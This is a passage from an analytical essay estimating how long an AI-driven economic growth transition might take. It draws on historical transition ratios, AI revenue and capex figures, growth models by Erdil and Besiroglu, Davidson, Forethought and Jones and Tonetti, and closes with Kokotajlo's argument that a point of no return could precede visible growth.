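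Spending on data centres and chips is larger. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), counted $410 billion of capital spending by the four companies in 2025, not all of it for AI. World output at market exchange rates, the right comparison for spending in current dollars, is about $120 trillion a year.

| | Amount | Share of world output |
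|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $20 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, summer 2026 | $105 billion | 0.09% |
| Capital spending by four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 0.3% |
| Capital spending by the same companies, planned for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.6% |

The planned $315 billion rise in capital spending is about a quarter of 1 per cent of world output. If all of it were for AI and were extra production, it would add a quarter of a percentage point to world growth in 2026. That is half of what Hanson called a typical fluctuation, and smaller than the fall in growth between 2025 and 2026. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that AI investment is helping to keep world growth above 3 per cent despite the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. The war could have cut growth to 2.5 per cent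 if countries hadn't drawn down reserves and found other suppliers. A single energy shock can therefore hide an AI contribution of this size.

A small AI share of output doesn't rule out a transition. The next table shows an invented economy in which AI output starts at 0.1 per cent of the total and triples every year, while all other output grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | AI's share of output at the end of the year | Growth of total output |
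|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 7 | 64% | 78% |
| 8 | 84% | 129% |

For the first two years, the growth figures look like ordinary variation. By the third year they are unusual, and five years later output more than doubles in a year. The real figures for 2026 fit an economy in year 1 of this table and an industry that grows quickly for a few years and then levels off equally well.

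Hanson himself gave a reason for doubt in 2000, when he wrote that many processes grow much faster than the economy, but nearly all of them slow down as the size of the economy begins to limit them. By his account, computer hardware had by then been doubling every one to two years for decades, and world growth did not speed up afterwards. When Finney forwarded Hanson's 2004 essay to a mailing list, he quoted an older essay in which Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Finney asked how that conclusion could fit with a new growth mode arriving within a few years.

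Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI adds to output. Many of the customers are businesses, whose purchases count towards world output only through the value of what they go on to produce. If an AI service replaces a more expensive one, measured spending can fall while people get just as much. Investment can instead overstate AI's contribution, since a data centre counts as output in the year it is built, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. The IMF, quoted in Business Standard, says it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will deliver faster productivity growth. Its forecasts can't settle the question either, because they assume the AI boom will moderate, according to The Korea Times.

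Revenue can still be evidence against some views of takeoff. Christiano argued in 2023 that people who expect a fast takeoff must think AI will have only a limited economic effect beforehand, between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. If they consider each order of magnitude in that range equally likely, every tenfold increase in revenue without an explosion rules out a sixth of their original probability. He guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, and calculated that two-thirds of the range would be ruled out by $100 billion. If the reports are right, the two companies' annualised revenue passed $100 billion in the summer of 2026.

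The researcher debating Christiano rejected the argument. He expected a fast takeoff to come from a kind of AI that didn't exist yet, so his view implied nothing about how much money existing systems would earn. He thought it had long been obvious that ordinary software could earn at least $1 billion a year, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion. Christiano replied that the view did have implications for existing systems, because if they transformed the economy first, the takeoff would be slow whatever came later. Their disagreement would narrow at much higher revenues. Christiano thought tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, but that at tens or hundreds of billions the likelihood would depend on how one values speculative investment in AI.

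Growth in total output shows a change later than AI revenue does, but is harder to misread. Erdil thought that, without a transition, there was a 15 per cent chance of world growth exceeding 6 per cent, through economic reforms or a boom in poorer countries, and a chance of 1 per cent or less of it exceeding 10 per cent. In the invented economy, growth passes 6 per cent in the fourth year and 10 per cent in the fifth, three years before output first doubles within a year.

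## Judging whether the ratios apply to AI

The forecast of about six years for an AI-driven transition assumes that a transition's length is proportional to the economy's doubling time. Today's economy doubles about 40 times as fast as a farming economy did, so on this assumption its growth rate would also change about 40 times as fast. Whether that is plausible depends on which parts of a transition speed up when the economy does.

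### Why a transition might keep pace with the economy

People have to invent a new growth mode, invest in it and copy it, and all three have sped up as output has grown. In Kremer's account, a larger population has more ideas. A richer economy saves more each year, so it can replace its tools sooner, and better transport and communications help people copy what works elsewhere. If all three speed up in proportion to growth, a transition takes the same number of doubling times whenever it happens.

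Since the late nineteenth century, birth rates have fallen as countries grew richer. Coefficient Giving argues that this broke the link from output to the number of workers and so stopped growth from accelerating. AI could restore the link, because an economy can spend its output on more AI workers. Raising and training a person takes about two decades, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system onto as many chips as it can buy.

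Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, turn this idea into two models. In the first, the economy invests in machines, AI workers and research. Suppose that doubling the machines and workers multiplies output by 2^d, and that each 1 per cent rise in research spending eventually improves technology by r per cent. Growth then keeps accelerating if

r + d > 1.

With r = 0.32, taken from a study of US productivity, d has to be above 0.68. Theory suggests d is about 1, since a second copy of every factory and worker should produce as much as the first.

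The second model has no technological progress at all. The economy saves a share s of its output and builds AI workers at a cost of c dollars each, which gives long-run growth of about

1,262 × s × c^(−0.7) a year.

From 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, they put c at about $15,000. A savings rate of 20 per cent then gives growth of 30 per cent a year. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, the high end of the estimates they use, c is $150,000 and growth is only 6 per cent. They assume that chip prices halve every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in about eight years.

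### Delays that don't shrink

Other parts of a transition take a fixed number of years. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a new factory currently takes one to two years to build, although very ambitious projects have taken less than one. Faster economic growth also doesn't shorten a drug trial that follows patients for two years.

Institutions also have timetables. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even during the pandemic, its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

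Habits may be slower still, because societies change partly by replacing their members. The table counts the transitions in human generations of 25 years.

| Transition | Length | Length in generations | Old doubling time in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 5,000 years | 200 | 9,200 |
| Industry | 250 years | 10 | 36 |
| AI-driven, if it takes 5 years | 5 years | 0.2 | 0.9 |

During the first two transitions, children could take up work that their parents never learned. A five-year AI transition would last only a fifth of a generation. If a working life lasts 40 years, about an eighth of workers would retire in that time, and nearly everyone else would have to change jobs in mid-career or see AI take over their work. The economy's doubling time is also now shorter than a generation, so any time ratio below 0.9 implies a transition that takes less than a generation. No earlier transition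 happened that quickly, so the historical record doesn't show whether it is possible.

We couldn't have detected such a limit from the past ratios. Suppose every transition needs a fixed 20 years plus a part that scales with the doubling time. Twenty years is 0.4 per cent of the farming transition and 8 per cent of a 250-year industrial one, which is less than the uncertainty about their dates. Subtracting it from industry's 250 years leaves 230, or 0.26 of a farming doubling time. At that ratio, the scaled part would take 6 years today and the whole transition would take 26. The historical record fits this forecast as well as it fits the six-year one.

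Erdil and Besiroglu did test one kind of delay. In an appendix, they assume that spending turns into working machines only gradually, with an average delay of D years. If growth would be g without the delay, it is instead the positive solution λ of

λ² + λ ÷ D = g ÷ D.

When the delay D equals 1 ÷ g, where g is the undelayed growth rate, growth falls to 62 per cent of g. They conclude that this effect is small enough to ignore. That is reasonable for growth of 30 per cent a year, but by the same equation a fixed delay reduces growth by a larger share as g rises.

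| Doubling time without a delay | Doubling time with an average delay of two years |
|---|---|
| 2.3 years (30 per cent a year) | 3.3 years |
| 7 months (120 per cent a year) | 15 months |
| 2.3 weeks (Hanson's simulation) | 14 weeks |

A two-year delay makes Hanson's new growth mode six times slower but barely affects a forecast of explosive growth in the ordinary sense.

Fixed delays matter only for steps that the economy can't skip, overlap or work around. Forethought expects manufacturers to convert existing factories before they need new ones. People can also get around laws. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers moved both abroad. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10 to 33 per cent. But a rule that held AI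 back for ten years would still more than double the six-year forecast, even if it didn't prevent explosive growth in the long run.

### What economic models imply

Economic models of AI start from assumptions about production instead of past transitions, so they are a partly independent check on the ratios. But they don't all measure the same thing, and some of the durations below include a wait before growth speeds up.

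The shortest estimate comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which forecasts the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do nearly all of it. The median forecast is three years, or 0.13 of the present doubling time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model as one of research-driven growth combined with estimates of the computing needed to train advanced AI.

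In those three years effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, rises 10,000-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the effective compute used in training was already growing more than tenfold a year, so a 10,000-fold rise would take at most four years even if the pace never increased. The estimated time therefore depends mostly on how large a rise is needed. The largest gap that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible is about ten powers of ten, which at tenfold a year would take ten years, or 0.4 of a doubling time. Either way, the model covers only the time until AI could do cognitive work. Companies would need more time to put it to use, and automating physical work would add to that.

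Forethought's estimates cover the physical part, assuming cheap and abundant AI to direct workers and control machines, with physical technology at today's level. AI would first direct human workers, raising physical output perhaps tenfold. Robots would then build more robots. To estimate how fast, Forethought compares the value US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and machines, which is about twice as large. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought shortens to a year or less because AI could run factories more productively. As a second check, a $100,000 robot doing the work of six people who earn $40,000 each pays for itself in five months, though the cost of building new factories quickly would stretch that to a year or so.

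Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the doublings take 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 years and so on, and their total never exceeds 6 years. The limit is 2 years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, and 10 years if it doubles after every five. These limits are about 0.1 and 0.4 times the economy's present doubling time.

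The first doubling matters most, and its length is uncertain. Forethought's estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. If it takes three years, the six-year total becomes 18 years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Robots would also be a small part of the economy at first, so doubling their number would not double output.

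Erdil and Besiroglu say the slowest plausible takeoff, from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation, would last 30 to 40 years, or 1.3 to 1.7 doubling times. They find 80 years implausible, but they don't forecast a single duration.

Other economists expect a much longer wait because of "weak links", tasks that are hard to automate and hold back everything that depends on them. Charles Jones's simplest example is software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US output. Even an infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer, because people would still need food, buildings and everything else.

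A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper shows how weak links can lead to either a long wait or explosive growth. If machines do some tasks without limit, people and other limited inputs move to the remaining share of tasks, f. When tasks depend on each other to a moderate degree, this multiplies output by 1 ÷ f².

| Share of tasks not yet automated | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
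| 90 per cent | 1.2 times |
| 50 per cent | 4 times |
| 25 per cent | 16 times |
| 10 per cent | 100 times |
| 5 per cent | 400 times |

If machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks each year, automation adds about 2 percentage points to growth at the start, 4 points after 50 years and 20 points after 90. If they take over 5 per cent a year, it adds 10 points at the start and 30 points after 13 years. Nearly all the growth comes at the end in the first case, and the end is a century away. (The formula exaggerates early on, since it gives machines unlimited capacity. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.)

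Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to key sectors of the US economy. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so automation raises growth by moving work from people to machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's paper output is 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. The increase by 2040 adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, too little to notice. The explosion would be at least 74 years away, which is 3.2 doubling times of the world economy. It is 2.5 doubling times of the US economy, which the model describes, at 30 years per doubling.

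The result depends heavily on the pace of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than they allow. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

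Economists also disagree about which tasks will resist automation and whether those tasks will limit growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are essential, and finds that if at least one of them can never be automated, human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people check what AI produces. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

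| Source | What the duration covers | Years | Present doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI able to do 20 per cent to nearly all cognitive work | 3 | 0.13 |
| Forethought's figures | First robot doubling to doublings of days or weeks | 2–10 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Erdil and others' 2025 model, summarised by Shah and colleagues | Now until growth could exceed 30 per cent a year | 19 | 0.8 |
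| Erdil and Besiroglu, slowest case | First noticeable effect to full automation | 30–40 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Now until an explosion might be detectable | 74 or more | 3.2 or more |

The ratio for the industrial transition, 0.28, lies within Forethought's range and well below the ratios in the last three rows. This is weak support for applying the ratio to AI, because Forethought starts counting only when AI can already do the thinking. If the three years in Davidson's model come before Forethought's central estimate of six, the total is nine years, or 0.4 of a doubling time, excluding any delay from hesitation, law or the spread of robots between countries.

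The models also predict a less extreme new growth mode than Hanson's historical extrapolation does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) projects that output growth will rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which it estimates at 20 to 30 per cent a year, unless limits such as energy supply slow it down. Hanson's 2001 economic model of machine intelligence gave about 40 per cent, a doubling every 1.7 years, compared with every few weeks in his historical extrapolation. If these models are right about the eventual growth rate, the historical pattern implies 33 years, the figure calculated earlier for a tenfold speed-up, instead of six years.

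### Crawford's reading of the same history

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, draws the opposite lesson from past transitions. Each was faster than the last, so he expects the next to be faster than the industrial transition and to take decades.

His premise alone doesn't determine how long the AI transition would take. Going from 5,000 years for farming to 250 for industry is a 20-fold reduction, and another 20-fold reduction gives about 12 years. If farming took 3,000 years, the same method gives about 21 years, and if it took 8,000, about 8. The AI transition would take several decades only if the next reduction were smaller than the last. Fixed delays are a good reason to expect a smaller reduction, because they limit how short a transition can get.

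One reply to the forecast of decades is that the AI transition may have started years ago. A commenter suggested that the world might be seven years into a 20-year transition that began with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, or 20 years into a 50-year one that began with an earlier advance. The transitions would then end in about 2037 and 2054, and would last 0.9 and 2.2 times as long as the economy now takes to double. The commenter added that sustained growth in output per person appeared in Britain only about a century after the Industrial Revolution began, and that world growth peaked about a century after that.

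Dating the AI transition from an invention in 2017 is fair if the past transitions are also dated from their founding inventions, which makes them longer. But the world ratio of 0.28 measures transitions from when growth has visibly risen. World growth hasn't visibly risen yet, and the IMF expects it to be lower in 2026 than in 2025. The 2017 invention may turn out to have started a transition, but the six-year period in the forecast hasn't begun.

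### Two cases

With only two past transitions, the uncertainty is larger than the range between their ratios suggests. Suppose those ratios, 0.02 and 0.28, are exactly right and the next transition's ratio comes from the same distribution. The next ratio is then equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest of the three. There is therefore only a one-in-three chance that the next transition takes between 6 months and 6.5 years, and an equal chance that it takes longer.

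Any rule with two adjustable numbers will also fit two cases perfectly. One such rule replaces the constant ratio with a transition length proportional to some power of the old doubling time. Fitted to the two past transitions, it predicts an AI-driven transition of about 35 years if the foraging doubling time was 230,000 years, 8 years if it was 23,000, and four minutes if it was 1,700, the radiocarbon estimate. The last answer is absurd, but the two past transitions don't exclude the rule that produced it.

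The cases are also a selected sample, because historians single out farming and industry for the faster growth that came with them. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers changed daily life too, yet output per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's estimate that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth, so automation can continue for a long time without speeding growth up. An estimate of the chance that AI will cause a transition should also count technologies like electricity and computers. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this, but argue that none of them turned labour into something an economy can buy more of.

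Selection affects the estimated length of a transition as well as its probability. An abrupt speed-up is easy to notice, while one spread over several doubling times can look like steady acceleration and may not be counted as a transition. The known ratios are therefore probably lower than those of all past speed-ups.

The same shortage of cases weakens estimates of what might stop a transition. Growth has sped up by about one and a half powers of ten since the farming era, and Erdil and Besiroglu count one new bottleneck in that time, population growth. A simple rule for estimating the chance of rare events gives a 40 per cent probability that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu lower this estimate after looking at land, energy and capital. For a 40-fold speed-up, the same rule gives slightly more than 50 per cent, again based on a single event.

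### Whether output is the right thing to time

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to timing the transition by output. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come years before world growth rises. Faster growth requires new products, factories to make them, success against established firms, and AI cheap enough to replace many workers. A few very capable systems might be enough to gain political or military power, even if each cost a million dollars a day. Governments might also keep the best AI for themselves, so that little of its work reaches the market.

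In one of his scenarios, inventions take several years to affect output while AI research keeps accelerating. By the time the first inventions reach the market, much more powerful ones exist, and growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent. The output figures would show a very short transition, even though the world had been changing quickly for years.

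Late effects on output would not be unusual. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology must first spend heavily on reorganising, and statistics miss much of this investment, so the measured gains come later. But poor measurement is unlikely to hide a growth explosion completely. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014.

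Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still close to its old trend. If the industrial transition ran from 1700 to 1950, much of the struggle for world dominance was over before the period the ratio covers.

A commenter replied that growth in the conquering countries was already unusual. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700, about twice the world rate for those two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better guide than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supports his argument less than he had thought. He still considered it plausible that the point of no return would come first. The British ratios, which start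 earlier and range from 0.2 to 2.4, are therefore more relevant to his concern than the world ratio of 0.28. But both measure how long growth took to change, and he wants to know how long people will have to act.
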